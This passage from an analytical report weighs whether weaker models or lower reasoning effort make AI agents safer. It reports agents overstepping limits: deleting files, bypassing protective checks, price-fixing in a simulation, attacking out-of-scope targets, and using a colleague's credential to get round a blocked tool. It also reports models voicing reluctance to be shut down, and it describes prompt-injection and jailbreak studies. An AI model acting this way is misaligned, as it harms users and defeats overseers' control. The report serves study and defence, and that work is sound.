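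However, more capable models did not always resist injections better. Mythos 5 is more capable than Mythos Preview but did worse in three of the four sets of tests. In the browser tests, Mythos 5 did barely better than Opus 4.8, and nearly a third of the injections it read from professional testers succeeded.

The added safeguards made more difference there than the choice of model. They cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%, which was lower than the rate against Mythos 5 with equivalent safeguards. After Anthropic updated the safeguards, attacks almost never worked on any of the models. A company could therefore be safer with a weak model and good filters than with a strong model and poor filters. These figures come from tests that Anthropic was using to improve the defences, so new attacks would probably succeed more often.

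OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, was significantly more robust to prompt injection than its less capable predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies tested their own products, but the Gray Swan results provide some outside support. A weaker model is therefore riskier for an agent that reads documents from strangers, unless other safeguards compensate.

### Reckless and unrequested actions

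The best evidence that weaker models fail less comes from cases where an agent goes beyond what its user asked for. Anthropic collected internal coding sessions in which Claude models had acted destructively without permission, such as by deleting files or changing live databases. It cut each session just before the destructive step and let different models continue for up to eight actions in a simulation. Mythos 5 acted destructively more often than Opus 4.8 and bypassed protective checks more often. Its actions also tended to have a larger impact, such as changing a shared database instead of code on one machine.

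The test deliberately recreated situations where models had already gone wrong. Anthropic still flagged such behaviour in only 1–2% of sessions. In its broader audit, two AI investigators each tested every model on about 1,450 scenario descriptions, for about 2,900 sessions per model. Mythos 5 was about as aligned overall as Opus 4.8. It was slightly more reckless with tools than Opus 4.8 but much less reckless than the weaker Sonnet 4.6. Replacing Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8 would probably have reduced reckless actions, while replacing it with Sonnet 4.6 would have increased them.

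Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in simulated businesses, had Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 run competing vending machines and told them that only the most profitable would continue operating. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 was the only one to initiate price-fixing. It sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, but even after adjusting for that, it colluded at more than twice Opus 4.8's rate. In its reasoning, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" before going ahead. It refused to commit insurance fraud, and some of its reasoning suggested that it was more willing to break rules because the setting was simulated.

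Fable 5 normally passes requests on certain dangerous subjects to Opus 4.8, but nothing in Andon Labs' tests triggered this fallback. The filter screens for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, which don't come up in running a vending-machine business. Restricting capability by subject therefore does nothing to prevent misconduct in ordinary commercial work.

The largest difference between a stronger and a weaker model comes from simulated security tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI published the results on 28 September 2026. The models had permission to attack only certain targets. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often each model completed an attack on the supply chain (code that other programs depend on) of out-of-scope software. GPT-6 Astra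 did so in 29.2% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while GPT-5.5 never did.

AISI tested Astra before its public release and turned off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity, so the rates describe the underlying model, not what a customer would see. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. The model may have detected that it was in a simulation and behaved differently. AISI considers this the main limitation of the test.

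A completed attack requires both the willingness to exceed the limits and the skill to succeed. If Astra and Sol had each tried in 30% of runs, but only about a fifth of Sol's attempts had worked, their rates of completed attacks would have been close to those observed. The difference in skill is certainly large. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a December test on a simulated company network in which Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none. But skill is probably not the whole explanation, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned activities more often than the older models did. The distinction between willingness and skill matters less for the failure claim than it might seem, because a model that tries and fails usually does less damage, which is one of the ways lower capability is supposed to help.

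Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, whereas Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks. The test is therefore most informative about agents that work without anyone available to answer them.

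OpenAI's own tests suggest the opposite. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. A blog post by the security company Socket, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, quotes OpenAI as saying that Sol "went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time", compared with 0% for Astra.

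Both findings may be right because the tests covered different work. OpenAI's simulation used the company's internal coding tasks, whereas AISI asked for hacking and switched off the safeguards. Astra may overstep less often in ordinary work but do more damage when it oversteps in a task that already calls for attacks. The 0% figure is harder to reconcile with AISI's results, and at least shows how much such rates depend on the test. AISI's finding deserves more weight for cybersecurity work because AISI does not sell the model, but it provides little evidence about an agent that checks invoices.

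In an earlier AISI comparison, rule-breaking also did not rise steadily with capability, and it differed more by developer than by model strength. AISI counted how often models broke the rules of a cybersecurity evaluation, for instance by taking prohibited shortcuts to the hidden text they had to find. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.4 broke them in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 broke them in 9.1% and the stronger Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

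### What depends on access

The tests suggest that a business that switches to a weaker model should expect its agent to make more mistakes on hard problems and to follow planted instructions more often. But the agent may take fewer damaging actions on its own initiative, most clearly in security work. The tests show no consistent pattern in whether weaker models invent answers more or less often. The harm any of these failures can do depends largely on what the agent can access.

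Anthropic notes that prompt injection is especially dangerous when an agent can both see private data and act on the user's behalf. An agent that can read invoices but not pay them may still be tricked into recommending a fraudulent payment, but a person or another program would have to approve it. Removing the payment tool limits the harm from attacks, mistakes and recklessness, whether the model is weak or strong. Unlike switching to a weaker model, it doesn't reduce accuracy.

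Access also partly explains why agents in another AISI exercise acted against real systems. Willison points out that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and OpenAI adds that nobody had told them how they were allowed to use it.

Limits on access work only if something enforces them. In one of Anthropic's simulated audits, Mythos 5 had to submit a code change with a tool that the system had blocked for security reasons. It found another employee's access credential in the same environment, noted that using it was "ethically questionable", and submitted the change under that person's name. A weaker model might not have found the credential, so low capability gives a careless administrator some accidental protection. That protection disappears when the company upgrades to a better model without removing the credential. AISI has warned that stricter barriers such as isolation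 and monitoring could also become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee, Help Net Security reports.

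## Reasoning effort: does a model that thinks less behave more safely?

Varying reasoning effort gives a cleaner test than comparing a strong model with a weak one, because the model and task stay the same while the amount of computation changes. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 did this. In most of their tests, a model that thought less was easier to attack, but it was more accurate on some ordinary tasks.

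### How budgets and effort settings work

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. This working is made of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and produce, and every token takes computation. OpenAI tells developers to expect from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. It charges for these tokens but does not show them to the user.

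The crudest way to control how long a model reasons is to set a token budget. Researchers who run a model on their own machines can enforce one through budget forcing. When the model reaches its limit, the software cuts off the reasoning and inserts "Final Answer:", so the model has to answer from the reasoning it has done so far. If the model tries to stop early, the software inserts "Wait" to keep it reasoning.

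OpenAI and Anthropic instead offer effort levels, which the caller chooses with each request. OpenAI's model reference page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists five levels from "low" to "max". Anthropic's developer guide, *Effort*, calls an effort level "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort Claude still thinks about a hard problem, but less than at high effort. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the only hard limit is a cap on the total length of the reasoning and answer combined.

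The same effort level can also mean different things on different models. Anthropic's *Migration guide* advises developers to retest the levels on each new model rather than carry over an old setting. So a company that always uses "medium" does not hold capability constant as it upgrades.

At lower effort levels, Claude tends to make fewer tool calls and to act without first explaining its plan, and Claude Opus 4.7 keeps more closely to what the user asked for. Keeping to the request might reduce the unrequested actions that some stronger models took in tests of agents, but fewer tool calls also leave fewer chances to check a file before changing it. Anthropic offers this as advice on using the models, not as a safety result.

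### Attacks on a model that knows the rule

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They varied only the amount of reasoning and did not train the models against the attacks.

In the simplest tests, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker controlled that text and wanted the model to give a particular wrong answer, such as 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. One attack filled the space with worked examples that all ended in that answer. Longer attacks succeeded more often, but at any given length, their success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more.

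The fall was not always steady. When the attacker wanted the model to output seven times the correct answer, the attack failed against a model with very little reasoning, probably because the model could not follow the pattern in the examples. The attack worked when the model reasoned a little more, then failed again when it reasoned a lot more. Low capability protected the model in this case, but only at the lowest levels of reasoning.

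Zaremba and colleagues also tested the kind of attack that business agents face. The model had to answer a question using a web page that contained both the correct answer and planted instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED". In most settings, enough reasoning reduced the attacker's success rate to zero.

Forty human testers then attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They tried to get erotic, illicit, extremist or self-harm content that the model should have withheld. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers tested each level on the 80 prompts that had worked at the other four.

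| Measure | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Share of the 80 other prompts that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The attacker's work doubled from the lowest reasoning level to the highest. The small differences in the number of attempts among levels 2 to 4 may be chance, since each level had only 20 successes. Even at the highest level, a persistent person succeeded after about 23 attempts.

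Extra reasoning did not help against an attacker that could freely reword a harmful request. Zaremba and colleagues gave an attacking program up to 25 attempts per request, and it usually succeeded within a few, however much the model reasoned. Often one of its first moves was to remove any sign of harmful intent, which left a question that the model's policy allowed it to answer. The researchers attribute this to dual use, since the same information answered both the innocent question and the harmful one. Reasoning more carefully about a policy cannot prevent an answer that the policy permits. More reasoning did improve the model's resistance to a fixed collection of 35 published jailbreaks, in which the harmful intent usually remained visible.

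The researchers found a prompt that made models think less, which made o1-mini in particular more vulnerable. They note that a developer can monitor for suspiciously short reasoning.

### When outsiders can read the reasoning

Zaremba and colleagues worked with their own company's models. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea on 12 open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. The basic result held. With the largest budget, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of planted instructions, up from 35% with the smallest. It also protected a secret contained in its instructions about 80% of the time, up from 60%. The budget made little difference on plainly harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every budget.

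Those figures cover only the final answer. Wu and colleagues then checked whether the reasoning itself contained the secret, the planted instruction or the harmful content. Longer reasoning contained them more often in all three tests. In the planted-instruction test, the share of cases in which R1-Qwen-14B's reasoning did not contain the instruction fell from about 90% to below 20%.

This is because each extra token is another chance for a leak. If each token has at least a probability *p* of revealing something it should not, the chance of at least one leak in *L* tokens is at least 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*. With *p* at one in 10,000, this minimum is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

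How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who plants an instruction in a document wants the model to act on it, so the model does little harm by repeating the instruction while thinking. But someone who wants a password or a recipe for a weapon can copy it from the reasoning, even if the final answer is a refusal. Shorter reasoning therefore has a safety benefit where users can see the reasoning, as they can with any open-weight model. Hiding the reasoning helps but doesn't fully protect it, since participants in a public contest got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal hidden reasoning.

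Hiding the reasoning also does not help if the model can call tools while it thinks, since the damage may be done before it writes an answer. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling models that they could call tools while reasoning. As the reasoning budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens, the share of attacks that Phi-4-reasoning resisted fell from 100% to about 87%. The models had no real tools, so this shows a possible weakness, not how often a commercial agent would fail.

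### Ordinary tasks where longer reasoning hurts

The best evidence for having models think less comes from *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), in which Gema, Hägele and colleagues looked for tasks where longer reasoning lowers accuracy. Because they searched for such tasks deliberately, their results show that these tasks exist but not how common they are. On standard arithmetic tests, the same models stayed accurate however long they reasoned.

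Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In one set of experiments, they asked for a particular budget or effort level. In the other, they let the model decide how long to reason, collected five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest.

One task was to count two objects, so the answer was always 2. A question might begin "You have an apple and an orange" and end by asking how many fruits there are, with up to five irrelevant statements about probability in between. Claude Opus 4 was nearly perfect without extended reasoning, but as it reasoned longer its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%, or to about 80% when the irrelevant material was computer code. DeepSeek R1, an open-weight Chinese model, was given five probability statements and allowed to choose how long to reason. Its accuracy dropped from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its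 longest. OpenAI's o3 was more stable, and with code it improved as its effort level rose.

The models' written reasoning suggests why. It drew on every detail in the question, sometimes raised the simple answer, and then returned to the irrelevant details. Some models also treated an easy question as a famous hard one. For example, one question said that a room of people had a 50.7% chance of containing two with the same birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. These models began solving the birthday paradox.

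In a more realistic task, Opus 4 predicted 500 students' grades from facts about their lives. With little reasoning, it relied mainly on hours of study, which correlated with the real grades at 0.73. With more reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which were plausible but weaker predictors. Showing it 8 or 16 students with their actual grades largely corrected this.

On a set of 200 logic puzzles, longer answers were less accurate when the models set their own length. In the longest answers, the models tended to test every possibility and doubt sound deductions. Results were mixed when the researchers set the reasoning budget. Opus 4's accuracy improved, then declined, then recovered as the budget grew.

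This difference matters when deciding whether to lower the effort setting, because a model may write more as a result of already being confused, and cutting it short would then not help. Only the experiments with a set budget show what a developer could achieve by changing the setting. Their evidence is strong for Claude on the counting task, but inconsistent across models and tasks.

The decline also doesn't seem inevitable. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports a similar decline in models that answer questions about sound. Rewarding good reasoning as well as correct answers during training made longer reasoning an advantage. The best version reached 77.1% accuracy with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning, partly because its training also penalised unnecessary reasoning.

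### What models say about being shut down

Gema and colleagues also tested models on 15 sets of multiple-choice questions about safety-relevant behaviour. The clearest effect appeared on questions about shutdown, such as whether the model minded being unplugged in favour of a better assistant. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned longer, the share of answers in which it accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose slightly for o3, from 72% to 76%, and stayed at about 71% to 72% for R1. Most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend for any model.

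These questions measure what a model says about shutdown, not whether it would resist. Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any preference about being shut down. With a large reasoning budget, it described a reluctance to stop, though it often doubted that the feeling was real. Gema and colleagues suggest that the short denials may be less considered answers. If so, low effort would make the model sound safer without changing its disposition to act, and a safety test run only at low effort could miss the problem.

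The Delegation Risk Framework argued for tight reasoning budgets because deceiving an overseer takes computation. None of the four studies tests this directly. A direct test would give a model both a reason and an opportunity to deceive, and would be repeated at several levels of reasoning effort.

### Consistent errors and erratic ones

Two models can make equally many errors and still differ in how dangerous they are. One may get the same thing wrong every time, while the other fails unpredictably. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how this changes with the length of reasoning. They ran each model on the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

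- Error = bias² + variance
- Incoherence = variance ÷ error

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. An incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, while 1 means all its error comes from inconsistency.

Suppose a model repairs a program many times, and two tests check each repair. A pass scores 1 and a failure 0. For a test that the model passes with probability *p*, the error is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The table shows the average of each quantity over both tests for three invented models.

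| Model | Passes test A | Passes test B | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| Erratic | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Better but erratic | 80% | 80% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |

The consistent and erratic models fail equally often. A developer who tries the consistent model a few times will discover that it always fails test B and can avoid using it for such work. The erratic model might pass both tests during a trial and then fail them in use. The third model has the highest incoherence but the lowest error, and even its variance is lower than the erratic model's. Incoherence therefore describes the kind of error a model makes, not the amount.

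Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and safety questions. Incoherence was higher on the questions that made the models reason longer. Harder questions take more reasoning, which might have explained the result, so the researchers also compared long and short answers to the same question. The longer answers were still clearly more incoherent, although about equally accurate. (Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than small ones on easy questions and, less clearly, more so on the hardest.)

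Setting a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy on the science questions and slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. So the study does not show that making a model think less makes it more predictable. If anything, its budget experiments are weak evidence for the opposite. Hägele and colleagues suspect that a larger budget helps models notice mistakes and backtrack.

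Averaging several answers worked better. It divides the variance by the number of answers but leaves the bias unchanged. For the erratic model in the table, averaging four independent runs would cut the variance from 0.25 to 0.0625 and the incoherence from 50% to 20%. The researchers confirmed the pattern with o4-mini by combining up to 32 answers. The method suits questions better than actions, because some actions, such as deleting a database, can't be undone.

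Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to fail through something like an industrial accident than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. That would weaken one argument for limiting reasoning, because erratic failures do not form a plan. But the study used tasks with clear right answers, and the researchers did not think the models had been trained towards wrong answers. If the training goal is faulty, they expect consistent errors to dominate as models improve.

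### Why the results differ

The maths attacks and the counting task both put misleading text in front of a model, but more reasoning helped models resist the attacks and made them worse at counting. The most likely explanation is that the attacked models had a rule for handling the misleading text. Zaremba and colleagues told the models which text to ignore, and Wu and colleagues attribute their gains against planted instructions mainly to an explicit warning in the prompt. In the counting task, nobody said that the extra statements were irrelevant, so a model that reasoned for longer found more ways to use them. The examples of real grades worked like a rule because the model could check its reasoning against them.

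The effect of extra reasoning also depends on how a model was trained. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning most protects models that already resist attacks well, and that model size does not explain the pattern. A developer therefore can't make up for poor safety training by letting a model think longer. Training may also explain why Claude and OpenAI models behaved so differently on the counting and shutdown questions.

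All the models in the four studies date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models have had more training in when and how long to think, so the exact numbers may no longer hold. For an agent that handles text from strangers, the evidence still favours clear rules and enough reasoning to apply them. Less reasoning is more attractive on simple tasks with a lot of irrelevant material, where a developer can compare several effort levels and choose the most accurate.

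### Whether a low setting stops a misuser

An effort setting can limit misuse only if the misuser cannot change it. Developers who use OpenAI's or Anthropic's models through an API choose the level themselves, as do people who use Anthropic's app, including for Claude Fable 5. With an open-weight model, anyone can set any reasoning budget. A low default saves computation, but it does not stop someone planning an attack from selecting "max".

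A company that builds a product on one of these models can fix the effort level for its customers, but customers can still partly override it by how they word their messages. Anthropic says adding "Please think hard before responding" to a message encourages Claude to think more on that turn. A firm cap on output would be harder to get around, but it would cut off long answers to legitimate requests.

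A strong model keeps much of its ability even at low effort. All Things How, a technology website, reports these scores for Claude Opus 4.7 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert academic knowledge: 43.0% at low effort, 48.4% at medium, 53.2% at high, 55.4% at extra high and 54.7% at max. The low-effort score was more than three-quarters of the best score. The exam measures general ability, so the loss on a cyberattack or a biological protocol could be larger or smaller. Low effort would probably reduce performance more on long tasks with many dependent steps than on single questions.

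The scores also show that the highest effort setting is not always the most capable. In *Claude Opus 5*, a review of that model's system card, the blogger Zvi suspects that too much effort partly explains why the model failed some research experiments, including one in which it sat idle for hours. He argues that a risk assessment should consider "what a smart user can elicit". By that standard, a developer should test for dangerous capability at several effort levels and judge the model by its best result, since a misuser can also try several levels and use the one that works best.

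Repeated requests weaken the limit further. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model completes a harmful task 40% of the time at high effort and 10% at low effort. Someone who makes 20 independent attempts at low effort has an 88% chance of at least one success. This helps only if the person can recognise a success, which is easy for a program meant to break into a computer and much harder for a chemical recipe. If the model cannot solve the problem at all at low effort, all 20 attempts will fail, and the limit would be a real barrier until the user found a way to divide the problem into easier parts.

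## Claude Mythos Preview: keeping the strongest model for selected defenders

Unlike a low effort setting, which a misuser can raise, sharing a model only with chosen organisations prevents misusers from using it. Anthropic tried this with Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026. In the system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks), Anthropic wrote that the model's "large increase in capabilities" had led it to decide not to release the model to the public.

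The main concern was hacking, so this case is mostly about the misuse claim. *Overview*, a summary of the system card, notes that the restriction was not required by Anthropic's scaling policy, which sets out when a model needs stricter safeguards. The card also covers failure. Mythos Preview took destructive actions at a rate of 0.8%, compared with 25% two generations earlier, but Anthropic argued that the consequences are more severe when a more capable model does misbehave.

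### Who got the model, and why

In its launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that AI models could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It expected this ability to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use it safely, and wanted the makers of important software to find and repair their flaws first. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It eventually wanted to let users deploy models of the same class safely, which required safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to test these safeguards first on a less dangerous model.

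Project Glasswing had 12 launch partners, including Anthropic. Most were large technology companies, such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The others included the security firm CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in model credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

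On 2 June 2026, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). They had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

By the April launch, Mythos Preview had found flaws that people and automated tools had missed for years. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers had fixed both before Anthropic described them. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published cryptographic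 hashes, which are fingerprints of a text that do not reveal its contents. Outsiders can use them later to check that Anthropic knew about those flaws in April.

### Attacking a simulated network

AISI tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated attack on a company network called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

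In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, chance alone would produce an improvement at least this large almost one time in five. But the newer version also completed AISI's other simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that network before, so the improvement was probably real.

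Both simulations were easier than many real attacks. The model started with access to the network, faced no active defenders and was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

### The head-start argument

Anthropic did not expect to keep these abilities scarce for long. The case for the restriction is that it gives defenders a head start, which AISI calls "preparation time". A flaw stops being useful to attackers once someone has found it, a developer has written a patch (a correction to the software), and users have installed the patch. The restriction prevents attacks if all this happens before attackers get a comparable model, and otherwise only postpones them.

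If attackers are six months behind, defenders can close a flaw in time when finding and reporting it takes one month, patching it takes half a month, and getting the patch to users takes two months. But if the report first waits four months in a queue, the flaw is still open when the attackers catch up. The argument therefore holds only if the lead lasts, defenders use it, and patches reach users before it ends.

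### How long the lead lasts

Anthropic's lead over other large developers was short. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AISI found that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as many as Mythos Preview had in April. But OpenAI runs GPT-5.5 on its own servers and can still restrict its use, so Anthropic's lead over open-weight models matters more to the argument.

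Several groups have measured that lead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares models on an index that combines many tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports AISI's tests of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, compared GLM-5.2's overall ability with American models'. The Decoder reports a measurement by Lyptus Research, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a measurement for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model.

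| Measured by | Abilities compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | General (GLM-5.2) | about 6 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks (GLM-5.2) | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attacks (GLM-5.2) | just under 7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber tasks | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber (GLM-5.3) | 6–7 months |

If open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, one would match Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026. AISI warns that its measurements do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat a jump as large as Mythos Preview's. Mythos Preview seems to have kept its lead over open-weight models past early August. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 that month, and in October Epoch AI ranked it the best open-weight model on cyber tasks. A lag of 6 to 7 months would put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of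 January or February, before Mythos Preview.

A model a few months behind the best one is still useful to attackers. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. On that trend, a model 4 to 7 months behind can complete tasks about a third to just over half as long as the best model can.

Z.ai also delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The journalists Baptista and Chen quote an observer who believed no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay before. Two weeks adds little to a lead of several months. Z.ai may have had little time to plan, since it wrote in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's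 cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". The model uses the same base as GLM-5.2, so all of the improvement came from further training.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains how a capability can spread while the largest developers stay ahead. Better chips and training methods make it cheaper to train a model of a given ability. More people can then afford to train such a model (the access effect), and each developer can train a better model for the same money (the performance effect).

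Suppose a model as good as Mythos Preview costs $1 billion to train and the cost halves every year (these numbers are invented). After three years it costs $125 million, which many more companies and governments can afford. But a developer that still spends $1 billion can then train with eight times as much effective computation. So restricting any one model becomes less useful over time, but the leading developers can give defenders a new head start with each stronger model.

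A new head start helps only if the defenders' better model offsets the older one that attackers have. Software security is a fairly favourable case because once users install a patch, the flaw is gone for every attacker. Other dangers, such as a new poison, may have no equivalent repair.

Rivals can also catch up through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment. If distillation is part of how rivals catch up, withholding a model may also make its lead last longer, because rivals cannot collect its answers.

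### Whether defenders used it

Anthropic reported on 22 May, in an update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), that about 50 partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

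But only about 200 organisations had access after the June expansion, while Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. The list therefore covered roughly one in a thousand. The repairs these organisations made protected far more people, because everyone who updates a repaired browser benefits. A hospital or small company with its own software got no such help, and would face the new attacks all at once if an equally capable open-weight model appeared.

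Public models reduced this disadvantage. Anthropic says that many of them can already find large numbers of flaws, although they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. These customers were faster than open-source projects, largely because they were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers.

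The complete restriction lasted about two months. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class that routes risky security requests to a weaker model. Selected defenders kept privileged access to the full hacking abilities for longer. On 6 October Anthropic opened an expanded programme in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access to its strongest models, including Claude Mythos 5.1.

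### Whether repairs reached users

The evidence is weakest on whether patches reached users in time. Anthropic published the most detail about its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, which was separate from the partners' work. The table shows Anthropic's progress on high- and critical-severity flaws as of 22 May.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
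| Assessed by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The 530 serious flaws reported include 175 that nobody had checked, because some maintainers asked for unchecked reports. Maintainers had patched 14% of the 530. Cloud Security Alliance counts flaws of every severity and gives 97 patched out of 1,596 reported, or 6%. Maintainers had therefore patched only about 2% of the less serious flaws, so they were probably fixing the worst ones first. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* compares the 97 patches with more than 10,000 flaws, but the larger number covers flaws in the partners' own code, which the partners repair themselves and which this count excludes.

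If the remaining reports are confirmed at the same rate, the scan had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Even if maintainers wrote all 75 patches in the six weeks after the launch, fixing 3,900 flaws at that pace would take about six years. The actual pace should be much faster, since most reports were recent and maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Anthropic also thinks it missed some patches that maintainers made without announcing them, but it accepts that the low number of patches reflects a real problem. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they could not keep up.

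Attackers can also use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. They can compare the old and new code and build an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in, before users have installed the update. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches. It also built eight exploits that gave a user with few privileges full control of a Windows machine, working from 21 patches to the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system.

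Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the slowest of the Windows exploits took about 5.7 hours. Companies often cannot update that quickly, because they first have to test a patch and may have to shut systems down to install it. Some attackers already act within a day of a flaw's disclosure. Digital Today reports an attack on Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after disclosure, and one on Marimo, another program, after less than ten hours.

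Withholding Mythos Preview slows such attacks only if weaker models are bad at them. Anthropic found that its public models, with their safeguards switched off, could also build exploits from patches, though fewer than Mythos Preview could. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 built exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The exploits needed only one click from the victim. Attackers can therefore benefit from a rush of new patches without a model as good as the one that found the flaws, and defenders' head start helps least where users update slowly.

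### Whether Anthropic exaggerated

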